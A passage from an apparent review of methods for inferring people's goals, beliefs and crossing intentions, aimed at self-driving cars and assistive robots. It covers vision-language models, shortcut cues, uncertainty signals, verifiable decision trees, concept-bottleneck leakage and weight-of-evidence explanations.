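ToMnet was also tested on a grid version of a test from child psychology, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and the child has to say where the owner will look. In the grid, objects sometimes changed places outside an agent's field of view, and ToMnet learned to predict that the agent would still head for the old location. Its predictions therefore took account of false beliefs, although the main network had no variable representing beliefs. But the agents were simple programs in tiny worlds, and ToMnet could learn from far more episodes than anyone could record of a wheelchair user reaching for cups.

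In traffic, large networks trained on recordings of real road users have replaced earlier methods of learning from trajectories, usually without modelling each individual's character. To infer beliefs, researchers now often combine language models with inverse planning. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes several such systems. In one, a language model supplies the likelihoods for Bayes' rule. Another uses a planner's action probabilities to train a model that then infers mental states in a single step.

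Liao and colleagues built a system that keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did. They tested it with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, on 50 scenarios in which an object could move without a person noticing. The system always gave the object's true location, with or without the records. When the person had missed the move, it correctly identified where they believed the object was 22% of the time without the records and 99% with them. An assistant that makes this mistake would misread someone who opens an empty cupboard to look for a cup that has been moved. The test supplied an orderly list of events, though, and a household robot would first have to work out what each person had seen.

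### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and has been trained on a wide range of both, so researchers can use it to predict whether a pedestrian will cross without training it on crossings. They call this zero-shot prediction. They give the model video or a series of frames, often with a coloured box around the pedestrian, and a prompt in ordinary language. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) does this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and raw video. The same kind of model can interpret household requests, as in HEIR and IntentVLM, so designers do not need a new dataset for every setting.

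Language models' zero-shot predictions are still less accurate than people's. In *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) collected night-time dashcam footage from Amsterdam, New York, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Madrid. People predicted crossings with 88% accuracy (F1 score 0.80), ChatGPT with 79% (0.64) and Gemini with 60% (0.43). Takken and You did not run the same comparison in daylight, so darkness may not explain the gap. They also kept only footage in which pedestrians were clearly visible, but a car at night must also respond to pedestrians who are harder to see.

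Specialised training still makes a large difference. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) tested several vision language models on first-person video. Without extra training, they did worse than a smaller network built for the task and often struggled with questions about traffic. Asking them to reason step by step or adding visual marks to the images did not improve their accuracy. After training on crossings, the best models beat the specialised network by 9% in accuracy. Information about where the person was looking also became more useful after this training.

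Vinkestijn and You also adapted a vision-language model to the task. They tiled eight frames into one image, marked the pedestrian with a red box and described the car's recent speed in a sentence. The prompt listed seven cues to check, including the direction of the head, the traffic light and whether anyone else was crossing. The model had to answer "yes" or "no". Instead of using only the answer, the software took the probabilities that the model gave to each word and calculated:

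q = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

On PIE, the adapted model alone had a lower F1 than TrEP at every horizon, 0.58 against 0.68 at three seconds. A weighted average of the two models' scores had a higher F1 than either, 0.73, so the language model evidently used information that the box and speed did not contain. It may have done worse alone partly because Vinkestijn and You shrank each frame to 336 by 336 pixels to fit the model on one graphics processor, which left a distant pedestrian only a few pixels across.

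### What learning gains over hand-built models

The main advantage of neural networks and language models is that they can use cues that are hard to put into a cost function. Vinkestijn and You looked at pedestrians in the PIE dataset four seconds before a possible crossing, and found that 73% of those who later crossed had their heads turned toward the road, compared with 37% of the others. Direction of movement was weak evidence, since 38% of those who crossed were moving toward the road, compared with 30% of the others.

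If 27% of pedestrians cross, as in the four-second test cases from PIE, then by Bayes' rule a head turned toward the road raises the probability of crossing to about 42%, and a head turned elsewhere lowers it to about 14%. A designer could add this one cue by hand, but it would be much harder to write down how its meaning changes with the traffic light, the distance to the car and the behaviour of other people. A network can learn these relationships from examples.

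The drawback is that the network is a black-box model, with no goals, beliefs or action costs for an engineer to inspect, so researchers have to find out what it relies on by changing its inputs or retraining it without some of them.

### Accidental cues

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks that forecast a car's path rely on road users who have no influence on it. Five people watched each scene and marked every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian that could affect the driver. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one of the five marked it, and on average only 13% met this standard.

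The researchers then deleted all the irrelevant road users and ran the forecasts again. These deletions should not have affected the forecasts, but the forecast error changed by 25% to 38% on average, relative to the original error. The change was very small in most scenes but more than a metre in a few. In one of these, the network had correctly included a right turn among the car's possible paths. Once parked cars and other irrelevant road users were deleted, it no longer did, so its forecasts no longer included the car's correct goal.

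The percentages include both improvements and deteriorations, so they measure how much the forecasts depend on irrelevant information, not how much worse the forecasts became. Training on more data helped, as did randomly deleting irrelevant road users during training.

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to measure how each road user affects forecast accuracy. A road user's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy from adding it to the scene, taken over every order in which the road users could be added. Suppose the forecast error is 1.0 metres with nobody else in the scene, 0.8 with a cyclist, 1.1 with a parked van and 0.9 with both. In either order, adding the cyclist reduces the error by 0.2 metres and adding the van increases it by 0.1 metres.

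In real scenes, a few road users improved the forecasts and many made them worse. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the networks did little better than if they had ignored other road users. When Jost and colleagues trained the same design several times, which road users helped also varied from one trained network to another. This is a problem for explanations, because one network might base its forecast on the cyclist and another on the van, even though both have the same design and training data. A filter that limits how much information about other road users reaches the forecast made the networks more robust, and often more accurate.

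Networks that predict pedestrian crossing have a less obvious shortcut in the speed of the car carrying the camera. Removing speed lowered the F1 of *TrajFusionNet+* on PIE from 0.87 to 0.81. Li and colleagues found that removing speed lowered their network's accuracy on PIE from 0.90 to 0.83, while removing everything about the pedestrian's behaviour, such as gaze and gestures, lowered it only to 0.88. The adapted language model depended on speed too. Its F1 at two seconds was 0.70 when its prompt mentioned only speed, and 0.63 when it mentioned all seven cues.

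Speed is partly a legitimate cue, because people do step out when a car slows down. But the cars in these recordings had human drivers, who may have slowed down because they judged that someone was about to cross. The network can then predict crossing from the driver's reaction instead of the pedestrian's behaviour. This could become circular in a self-driving car, because if the software predicts that the pedestrian will wait, the car keeps its speed, and the steady speed becomes further evidence that the pedestrian will wait. To separate the car's effect on the pedestrian from the driver's reaction, researchers would have to vary the car's speed independently of what the pedestrian is about to do, since removing speed from a recording cannot separate the two.

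### New places and conditions

Most published scores come from training and testing on the same dataset. PIE comes entirely from Toronto in clear daylight, while JAAD covers several places in North America and Europe. *TrajFusionNet+* trained each network once on the two datasets combined, then tested it on each dataset. It had to leave out speed because JAAD has no exact figures for it. The F1 of the paper's own network on PIE fell to 0.77, from 0.81 when it was trained on PIE alone, also without speed. Another network's F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.57, and on JAAD it predicted that every pedestrian would cross. These drops, despite the extra training data, suggest that the networks had previously adapted to the peculiarities of a single dataset.

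Vinkestijn and You ran a stricter test, training only on PIE and testing on JAAD. The table shows the AUC at each horizon.

| Network and test set | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP, PIE | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Adapted language model, PIE | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| TrEP, JAAD | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Adapted language model, JAAD | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

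On JAAD, TrEP was no better than guessing at three and four seconds. The language model held up better, perhaps because a turned head means much the same in any city, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing. JAAD has only 59 test cases at four seconds, about 20 of them crossings, so the exact figures at that range are unreliable, and the drop from PIE to JAAD at one and two seconds is better evidence.

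Neither dataset has enough night-time clips to test how well these networks work in the dark. According to Takken and You, PIE has none and JAAD has three. A network could therefore score well on PIE and still fail in a night-time situation like the Tempe crash. A similar problem arises if designers train an assistive arm's network on people with steady hands and then give the arm to someone with a tremor.

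### Signalling doubt

A predictor would be safer if it could flag its unreliable predictions. The probability it assigns to an intent only partly does this. A network may output 0.5 because the evidence in a familiar scene is balanced, but it may also output 0.95 in a scene unlike any in its training data.

Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, add two warning signals to a network that predicts whether pedestrians intend to cross. For the first, the network represents each case as a bell curve instead of a single point. The signal is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between this curve and a standard bell curve. A large value is supposed to indicate an uncertain prediction.

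The other signal measures how far a case is from the training data. If x is the network's summary of the case, m is the average summary in training and Σ describes how the summaries vary, the squared Mahalanobis distance is:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Dividing by the variation matters because a difference of 2 is unremarkable for a feature that often varies by 5 but very unusual for one that varies by 0.1. The version that worked best makes this comparison separately for crossers and non-crossers.

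Ashayer and colleagues tested both signals on two versions of the PSI dataset. They calculated how often a wrong prediction got a higher warning score than a correct one; chance would give 0.5. The KL divergence scored 0.59 and 0.53, so it was almost useless for finding errors. The distance scored 0.77 and 0.66.

They then let the network abstain on the 20% of cases with the highest distance. Their abstract gives the gain in accuracy as up to 0.4 percentage points, but their detailed results show gains of 4.7 points on PSI 1.0 and 4.4 on PSI 2.0, so the abstract's figure is probably a mistake. A gain of 0.4 points on PSI 1.0 would mean that 13% of the rejected predictions were wrong, compared with 11% of all predictions, which is little better than rejecting cases at random. The table shows the better, detailed results for every 1,000 predictions.

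| | PSI 1.0 | PSI 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among all 1,000 | 112 | 292 |
| Wrong among the 200 rejected | 60 | 94 |
| Wrong among the 800 kept | 52 | 198 |

The distance helps identify errors, but many remain. On PSI 2.0, the more varied dataset, about a quarter of the predictions that the network kept were wrong. More than half of those it rejected were right, and each of these could make a car slow down unnecessarily. A car must still respond to the pedestrian when the network rejects a prediction, so it could treat the case as a possible crossing. An assistive arm could instead stop helping until the user's input became clearer.

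Ashayer and colleagues' examples also raise doubts about what the distance detects. When parked cars hid the lower half of a pedestrian's body, the distance was 26.8, almost the same as the 26.5 for someone in full view on a crosswalk, so the missing evidence did not trigger a warning. The distance rose to about 2,330 in a crowded scene. But that scene also lacked the written descriptions from human observers that the network takes as one input, and the missing text may have contributed to the high score. A car on the road would never have those descriptions, so the detector would need to be retrained and retested without them.

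## Building models whose reasoning can be read

An engineer who wants to know why a neural network predicts that a pedestrian will cross has to experiment on the network. Designers can avoid some of this work by restricting the model from the start. Some replace the network with small decision trees, which a person can follow step by step. Others keep the network but make it predict named quantities, such as what a person wants, before it predicts their goal. Both restrictions limit the information the model can use, which may make it less accurate.

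### Decision trees at a junction

*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) trains decision trees to infer which way a vehicle will go at a junction. It identifies the exits the vehicle can legally reach and computes nine features for each, including the distance to the exit, whether the vehicle is in the correct lane, its speed, its angle in the lane, and the distance to any oncoming vehicle. A separate tree for each exit and type of manoeuvre then converts the features into a score.

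In one example, a car approaching a T-junction can go straight on or turn left. The tree for going straight on starts with a score of 0.5. The car is in the correct lane, so the tree multiplies the score by 1.97. But the car points more than 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to the left, so the tree then multiplies the score by 0.30, giving about 0.29. The path through the tree is also the explanation. The lane suggests that the car will go straight on, but the angle suggests a left turn.

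The multipliers come from recorded traffic. At each point in a tree, the score is a / (a + b), where a is the share of vehicles heading for the tree's exit that reach that point, and b is the share of other vehicles that do. Suppose 800 recorded cars went straight on and 200 turned, and 40 of the first group and 25 of the second reached a certain point in the tree for going straight on. Then a is 0.05, b is 0.125 and the score is 0.29. A score below 0.5 means that the features count against the exit, even though most of the cars that reached this point (40 of 65) went straight on. To account for how common each exit is, GRIT multiplies the scores by the priors and rescales them to sum to one. If the tree for turning gives 0.71, the probability of going straight on is 0.62, which matches 40 out of 65.

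Brewitt and colleagues compared GRIT with two deep networks and IGP2's inverse planning on drone recordings of three junctions and a roundabout. One network, an LSTM that processes a vehicle's movements in sequence, was the most accurate method overall. GRIT was about as accurate at two of the junctions and slightly less accurate at the third and at the roundabout. The other network, which generates possible future paths and counts where they end, did much worse until vehicles had almost reached their goals. IGP2 was also less accurate than GRIT, partly because its planner found no route to the vehicle's true goal in 1% to 10% of cases, depending on the site.

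The LSTM was also the fastest method. GRIT came second and spent most of its time computing features, while IGP2 was too slow to run in real time. GRIT's trees were faster and more accurate than inverse planning, but their only advantage over the LSTM was that people could read and check them.

These accuracy figures leave out some difficult cases, because Brewitt and colleagues discarded vehicles that reached none of the listed goals. They also judged the trees readable themselves, based on an average depth of about six checks and on worked examples, and did not test this with users. Even a short path can mislead a reader, because explanations read off such models can contain many irrelevant conditions, as *No silver bullet* points out. For example, a tree might check whether a car is going faster than 30 km/h, then check its lane either way. Even if only the lane affects the result, the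 path still lists the speed as a reason. For decision trees, software can find and remove such conditions efficiently.

### Checking a tree for every possible input

Testing a model on recordings shows only how it behaves in those recordings. A tree is simple enough for an engineer to translate into logical statements and check with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The engineer states a property the tree should have and uses the solver to search for an input that violates it. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample. Brewitt and colleagues used the Z3 solver, which took 65 milliseconds per tree on average.

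| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| A car in the left-turn lane will most probably turn left | Proved |
| A car in the straight-on lane will most probably go straight on | Counterexample found |
| A car in the straight-on lane has a probability above 0.2 of going straight on | Proved |
| The leading goal never loses probability as the car gets closer, other things being equal | Counterexample found |
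| Being in the correct lane for a goal never lowers its score | Proved for 43 of 47 trees |
| If a car has stopped, seeing an oncoming vehicle never lowers the score of a goal that requires crossing its path | Proved for 44 of 47 trees |

The first four properties concern the T-junction. In the counterexample for the straight-on lane, a car is stopped 78 metres from the exit, pointing less than two degrees to the left, with another car stopped 33 metres ahead. The trees give scores of 0.05 for going straight on and 0.92 for turning left. After GRIT applies the priors, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.80.

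Brewitt and colleagues consider this prediction reasonable, since a car that slows down and angles left may well be about to turn. But it could also be waiting in a queue. The counterexample is specific enough for an engineer to decide which reading is right and change the model if necessary. It also gives the car an acceleration of −1 at a speed of zero, which could be true only at the moment of stopping. A solver can choose combinations of features that rarely or never occur on a road, so engineers also have to judge whether a counterexample matters.

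The check covers only the calculation from features to probabilities. It cannot detect that a camera has put the car in the wrong lane or that the list of goals is incomplete. If the software in the Tempe crash had used trees like these, a solver would not have revealed that the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk was missing. A property proved for the model can also be false for real drivers. When a driver in the left-turn lane intends to go straight on, GRIT will always favour the wrong goal while the car stays in that lane.

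### When part of the road is hidden

A decision tree that tests an oncoming car's speed needs an alternative to that test when a building hides the oncoming lane. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) presents OGRIT, an extension of GRIT for such cases. OGRIT identifies the areas the self-driving car cannot see and adds yes-or-no features such as "oncoming vehicle information missing". A tree can test the oncoming car's speed only after checking that the relevant area is visible.

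The usual training method adds one question at a time, choosing the one that best separates the goals. The question about visibility may not separate them by itself, so this method might never add it, and then it could not add the useful question about speed either. OGRIT's training method therefore evaluates the two questions together.

OGRIT also uses the same tree for a given type of manoeuvre at every site, whereas GRIT needs new trees for each junction. At the four sites where GRIT was tested, OGRIT gave the true goal a higher probability than GRIT did, and it performed almost as well as a version with access to all the hidden information. The LSTM performed best overall. OGRIT took 26 milliseconds per inference, compared with 4.9 for GRIT, mainly because it had to work out what was hidden.

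The LSTM also clearly outperformed OGRIT when both methods learned from seven roundabouts and were tested on another, especially in the last 40% of each trip. OGRIT's trees were very easy to read in this test because they used only one feature, the angle between the vehicle's heading and the exit, which was chosen because it carried over well to new places.

The solver proved that, at a junction where a vehicle can go straight on or exit left, missing information about oncoming vehicles never makes OGRIT more certain of the goal. This guarantee is useful because a model should not become more confident when it has less information. A car that stops at a junction should also be more likely to be turning right if oncoming traffic is hidden than if the road is visibly clear, because a hidden vehicle could explain the stop. The solver showed that this property does not always hold by finding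 a case where a stationary car 8.5 metres ahead explained the stop instead.

OGRIT does not account for what the other driver cannot see. It also still relies on fixed goal types, although the paper suggests answering "unknown" when every goal scores low. The trees could support this more easily than the extra-cost formula, which only compares goals with one another, because they score each goal separately.

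### Predicting desires and beliefs first

Nine features may be enough to describe a car at a junction, but where someone walks next can depend on their habits and on which places they think are open. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) used neural networks to infer both, but required the networks to output the person's desires and beliefs before predicting the destination.

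The model receives ten earlier trips and five recent trips by the same person, along with the completed part of their current trip. It uses the ten earlier trips to estimate how strongly the person prefers each of 24 places. It then compares the earlier trips with the recent ones to estimate whether the person believes each place is open. For example, if someone who often went to a café has stopped going, they may think it has closed.

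The final part of the model predicts the destination from the 24 desires, the 24 beliefs and a summary of the current path. Information about earlier trips can reach it only through the 48 named numbers. This restriction, the bottleneck, lets an engineer change one belief or desire and see how the prediction changes.

However, the model is only partly readable. It summarises the current path as 64 unlabelled numbers, and its final part is a small neural network. An engineer can read what the model infers about the person's desires, but cannot follow how it combines them with the path.

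Doering and colleagues trained and tested the model on simulated pedestrians. The 24 places were of six kinds, such as places to eat, study or exercise. Each simulated person chose a kind of place, picked one they believed was open, and walked there by a nearly shortest route. Every place was open, but in most trips the person wrongly believed three to five were closed. The table shows how often each method's top prediction was the correct destination, for people from the training data and for new people.

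| Method | Halfway, known people | Halfway, new people | 90% of path, known people | 90% of path, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with current path only | 28.0% | 26.5% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| Network with earlier trips | 31.5% | 28.8% | 47.2% | 45.2% |
| Same, also trained to predict desires and beliefs | 31.5% | 27.5% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| Network with the bottleneck | 36.3% | 36.1% | 58.5% | 60.4% |
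| Bayesian inverse planning | 34.8% | 40.4% | 67.7% | 71.3% |

The bottleneck network was 5 to 14 percentage points more accurate than its fairest comparison, a network that also learned to predict desires and beliefs but could still use everything it had extracted from the earlier trips. The training data contained only 2,040 trips, so the restriction may have helped by preventing the model from learning accidental patterns. Near the end of the path, both unrestricted networks with access to earlier trips did worse than the network that had only the current path.

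But this advantage was not reliable. In a separate comparison with five training runs of each network, the unrestricted network averaged 25.3% and the bottleneck network 19.6%. When the simulated people held more false beliefs, the two were nearly equal, at 30.2% and 30.5%. The experiments suggest that a bottleneck need not make predictions much worse, but they don't suggest that it generally improves them.

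The Bayesian method had an advantage because its movement model closely matched how the simulated people walked. Doering and colleagues treat its accuracy as an approximate upper limit, though the bottleneck network was slightly more accurate for known people halfway along the path. Once a known person had reached the destination, the Bayesian method was right 93% of the time and the bottleneck network 56%. The network averages information over the whole path, so the final position has too little influence.

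Changing a person's desires had a large effect on the model's predictions. When Doering and colleagues replaced those desires with an equal preference for the four places of another kind, the predicted probability of those places rose by an average of 34 percentage points for known people. It rose by about 15 points when they used a more realistic profile, based on the model's estimates for people seeking that kind of place.

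Changing the beliefs had much less effect. When Doering and colleagues marked a person's actual destination as closed, its predicted probability fell by only 1.5 points for known people and 2.4 for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because nobody in the simulation walks to a place they believe is closed. When they averaged the results for each person, so that repeated trips did not count as independent evidence, the fall was still clear for new people but only borderline for known ones.

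The model was also poor at identifying false beliefs, with an F1 score of about 0.39. Training it on more examples of false beliefs raised the score to 0.52. Removing the belief part changed the accuracy of its destination predictions by less than one percentage point, whereas removing the desire part reduced it substantially. Doering and colleagues argue that the belief part is still useful because it lets people ask what someone would do if they thought a place was closed. But the model's predictions in such cases are not yet good. An explanation such as "she is going to the library because she thinks the café is closed" could name a belief that she does not hold and that hardly affected the prediction.

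In a stricter test, the simulated people chose again with the same altered desires or beliefs. The model's first choice matched their new destination in 6% to 22% of cases. A perfect score was impossible because the simulated people chose partly at random, but the result shows that predicting a person's response is much harder than shifting the model's output in the right direction.

The researchers could run all these tests only because they had created the people's mental states. Recordings of real pedestrians don't show which places each one believed were open. Doering and colleagues suggest using visited places as evidence of desires, and changes of route after a public announcement as evidence of beliefs. This evidence is indirect, so a model trained on it could learn patterns of behaviour that merely resemble the beliefs in its labels.

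### Variables that contain more than their names suggest

Concept bottleneck models are networks that predict named concepts before giving an answer. A pedestrian predictor might first estimate "looking toward the road" and "standing at a crosswalk", then use these values to predict whether the person will cross. The model may be less readable than it looks, because the values can also carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage.

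For example, the network might give "looking toward the road" a value of 0.99 when the traffic light lets pedestrians cross and 0.91 when it does not. A person would read both as "yes", but the final part of the network can recover the state of the light from the difference. The display would then give the pedestrian's gaze as the reason for a prediction that depended on the light. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warned that concept values on a continuous scale can hide information in this way.

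*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the network may encode signs of spread in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value would then also change the hidden information, with unpredictable effects on the recommendation.

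Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a predicted concept with its true value. If the predicted concept contains more information about the final answer than the true value does, it has leaked:

I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A second score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts contain about one another. In a simple test with two yes-or-no concepts, the answer was "yes" if either concept was. When training put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, the values for the first concept came to resemble the answer more than the concept.

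Designers can look for leakage in other ways too:

- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tries to predict the answer from only the least relevant concepts. If their predicted values work better than their true values, they contain information from elsewhere.
- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the network. The labels then say nothing about the images or the answers, so accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% with ten equally common answers. A higher accuracy reveals leakage.

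Ordinary accuracy tests will not detect leakage, because it often makes the answers more accurate. A low leakage score is also not enough to show that a model's concepts explain its answers. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for extra information about the answer, while a model called ECBM scored only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts cannot explain the answer. Designers therefore also need to change the concepts and check that the prediction responds correctly, as Doering and colleagues did. Their desire test shows that the model uses the values labelled as desires, but it cannot show that those values contain no other information.

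One way to prevent leakage is to train the two parts of the network separately and round each concept to "yes" or "no" before passing it on. The final part then cannot use small differences such as 0.91 versus 0.99. Even so, the network may infer a concept from the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the concepts in such models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input images. A pedestrian network could learn to output "looking toward the road" whenever the image contains a crosswalk.

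### Whether readable models must be less accurate

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers often give up readability for no gain in accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or a car's lane, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a person's risk of being arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate.

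Readable models can also help people improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find errors and false assumptions in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin's other main objection is to explaining a black-box model with a second, simpler model. If the simpler model always matched the black box, people could use it instead. If it does not, some of its explanations must be wrong, and the user may not know which. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. By this standard, GRIT should replace the LSTM at the two junctions where they were about equally accurate, but the LSTM could still be used at the other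 two sites.

Other comparisons also suggest that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a readable model that adds up the separate effects of the features. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 tasks from drug research, in which models such as decision trees were slightly less accurate than opaque combinations of many models.

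Some of the gap between GRIT and the LSTM may also be due to how GRIT's trees were trained. Brewitt and colleagues used CART, a method from 1984 that chooses one question at a time. Rudin criticises CART because it can produce trees that are much larger or less accurate than necessary. But the LSTM had access to the whole history of each vehicle's movement, while GRIT's features mostly described the present moment, and a better tree could not recover information missing from its features.

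Images and video make this problem much harder. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but argues that designers can still make models readable in some ways without losing accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a strict concept bottleneck is often impractical because nobody can list every concept that matters. In one experiment, networks identified bird species from photographs using 22 named concepts. A strict bottleneck, using only these concepts, was right 47.6% of the time, while a network that could also pass on 500 unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time.

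Espinosa Zarlenga trained the second network to give the right answer even after someone corrected its concepts, and such corrections improved its predictions. The network also used the named concepts much as the strict network did. For each species, the two shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs on average, compared with 4.5 for two strict networks from separate training runs. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage can be harmless if people can still correct the concepts. When the list of concepts is incomplete, even a strict bottleneck can explain its predictions only partly, so on this view the strict design gives up a lot of accuracy without explaining any more.

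The 26-point gap would probably be smaller with a fuller list of concepts, since Espinosa Zarlenga had deliberately left this one incomplete. But the gap also measures how much of the network's success the named concepts could not account for. A reader who saw only the 22 concepts would get a seriously incomplete explanation, even if each concept was accurate.

The same trade-off applies to inferring intent. GRIT did well with readable trees because its data already contained each vehicle's position, speed and lane. In a self-driving car, neural networks would usually have to extract these from camera images, so a black box could still introduce errors before the tree was used. Designers do not have a similarly complete list of features for a pedestrian at the kerb.

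A designer who needs the unnamed information can keep it in a separate part of the model and measure how the prediction changes without it. If the model predicts that a pedestrian will cross, but switches to predicting a wait when the unnamed information is removed, then "the pedestrian is looking toward the road" does not adequately explain the original prediction.

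## Explaining why the system inferred this goal

A user who asks, "Why do you think I want the tissues?" needs one or two reasons drawn from their own behaviour, such as a turn of the joystick. Even a fully readable model does not directly provide these reasons, so the system needs a method for choosing them. *Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Miller and Vered, 2023) proposed such a method for systems that compute a probability for each goal. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) describes the research behind the method and tests it with more people.

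### How people explain someone else's goal

Alshehri and colleagues started by collecting explanations from people. Thirty-six participants watched 18 unfinished games of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes to storage locations, and rated how likely each location was to be the player's goal. A third explained why they had favoured a goal, a third why they had not favoured the others, and a third did both. The researchers kept 828 of the resulting 864 explanations. They also analysed 132 predictions that expert commentators made during matches of StarCraft, a strategy game.

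People often explained a whole series of moves by pointing to one of them. For example, one participant inferred that the player was about to push a box down to goal 2 because the player had "positioned itself on top of the box". Alshehri and colleagues call a move like this an observational marker. To explain why a goal was unlikely, Sokoban participants pointed to a move that counted against it or described what the player would have done instead.

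The resulting software, XGR, gives these kinds of reasons but leaves out the player's next moves, which people mentioned even more often than markers. That seems a missed opportunity, because the planner it uses already computes the rest of the route to each goal, and a user could check a prediction such as "you are about to turn left" a moment later.

### Weight of evidence

XGR chooses its markers by weight of evidence, a measure from the statistician I. J. Good. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, had already used it to explain machine-learning models, because it compares one hypothesis with another, as people tend to do when they explain things. For an observation o, a goal g and a rival goal g′:

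weight of evidence = log [P(o | g) / P(o | g′)]

A weight of 0 means that the observation is equally probable under both goals. With natural logarithms, a weight of 0.69 means that it is twice as probable under g. A negative weight means that it is more probable under the rival goal.

Inverse planning makes the weight easy to calculate. In the earlier grid example, the hand moved three squares right and one up. The moves to the right are on shortest routes to both the cup and the bottle, so they have no weight. The move up adds 2 to the extra cost of the bottle and nothing to that of the cup, so its weight is 2β, or 1 when β is 0.5. "Because your hand moved up" is therefore a faithful answer to "why the cup and not the bottle?"

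By Bayes' rule, the weight is also the change in the log odds when the observation arrives:

weight of evidence = log [P(g) / P(g′)] after the observation − log [P(g) / P(g′)] before it

XGR uses only the part before the minus sign. Alshehri and colleagues justify this by assuming that the goals start out equally probable, which makes the other part zero. But the other part stays zero only until an observation favours one of the goals. From then on, XGR's score for each new observation also includes the evidence from all earlier ones.

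### Answering "why" and "why not"

In Alshehri and colleagues' example, an agent moves through a grid of 45 numbered cells toward one of three goals. Its first four steps, right from cell 19 to cell 23, fit all three goals equally well. It then takes three more steps right, to cell 26, and one up, to cell 17. By the end, goal 2 is the most probable. The table shows XGR's scores for goal 2 over goal 1 and two weights calculated from the published scores.

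| Step | XGR's score, goal 2 over goal 1 | Weight of this step alone, goal 2 over goal 1 | Weight of this step alone, goal 2 over both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, right to cell 24 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 6, right to cell 25 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 7, right to cell 26 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 8, up to cell 17 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

After step 7, for instance, goal 2 has a probability of 0.40 and goal 1 has 0.20, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

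To answer "why goal 2?", XGR picks the step with the highest score, step 8, and gives the reason "because the agent has moved up from cell 26 to cell 17". To answer "why not goal 1?", it picks the step with the lowest score in the list, step 5. The list begins when goal 1 falls behind, so in this example step 5 is the move that put goal 1 behind.

XGR then works out what the agent should have done at step 5 if it had wanted goal 1. It plans a route to goal 1 from cell 23, where the agent was before that step, and selects the first action of that route. The full answer is that the agent moved right to cell 24, but would have moved up to cell 14 if it had wanted goal 1. Only step 8 distinguishes goal 2 from goal 3, so the answer for goal 3 is that the agent moved up at that step, but would have moved right to cell 27 if it had wanted goal 3.

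This counterfactual action is not always a clear test of the goal. An agent that moved right to cell 27 might still have wanted goal 2, because that move also starts a longer route to it.

In eight benchmark domains, generating the explanations increased computing time by 1.5% to 45%. Most of the added time went into planning the counterfactual actions.

### Which move was the real reason

Because XGR's scores accumulate, the latest observation tends to score highest. Suppose a wheelchair user swings the joystick toward the cup and then holds it steady for two seconds. XGR would probably give the last moment of steady steering as the reason, even though the swing did most to reveal the goal. If the robot had inferred the wrong goal, a user relying on this explanation would attribute the error to the steady steering instead of the swing.

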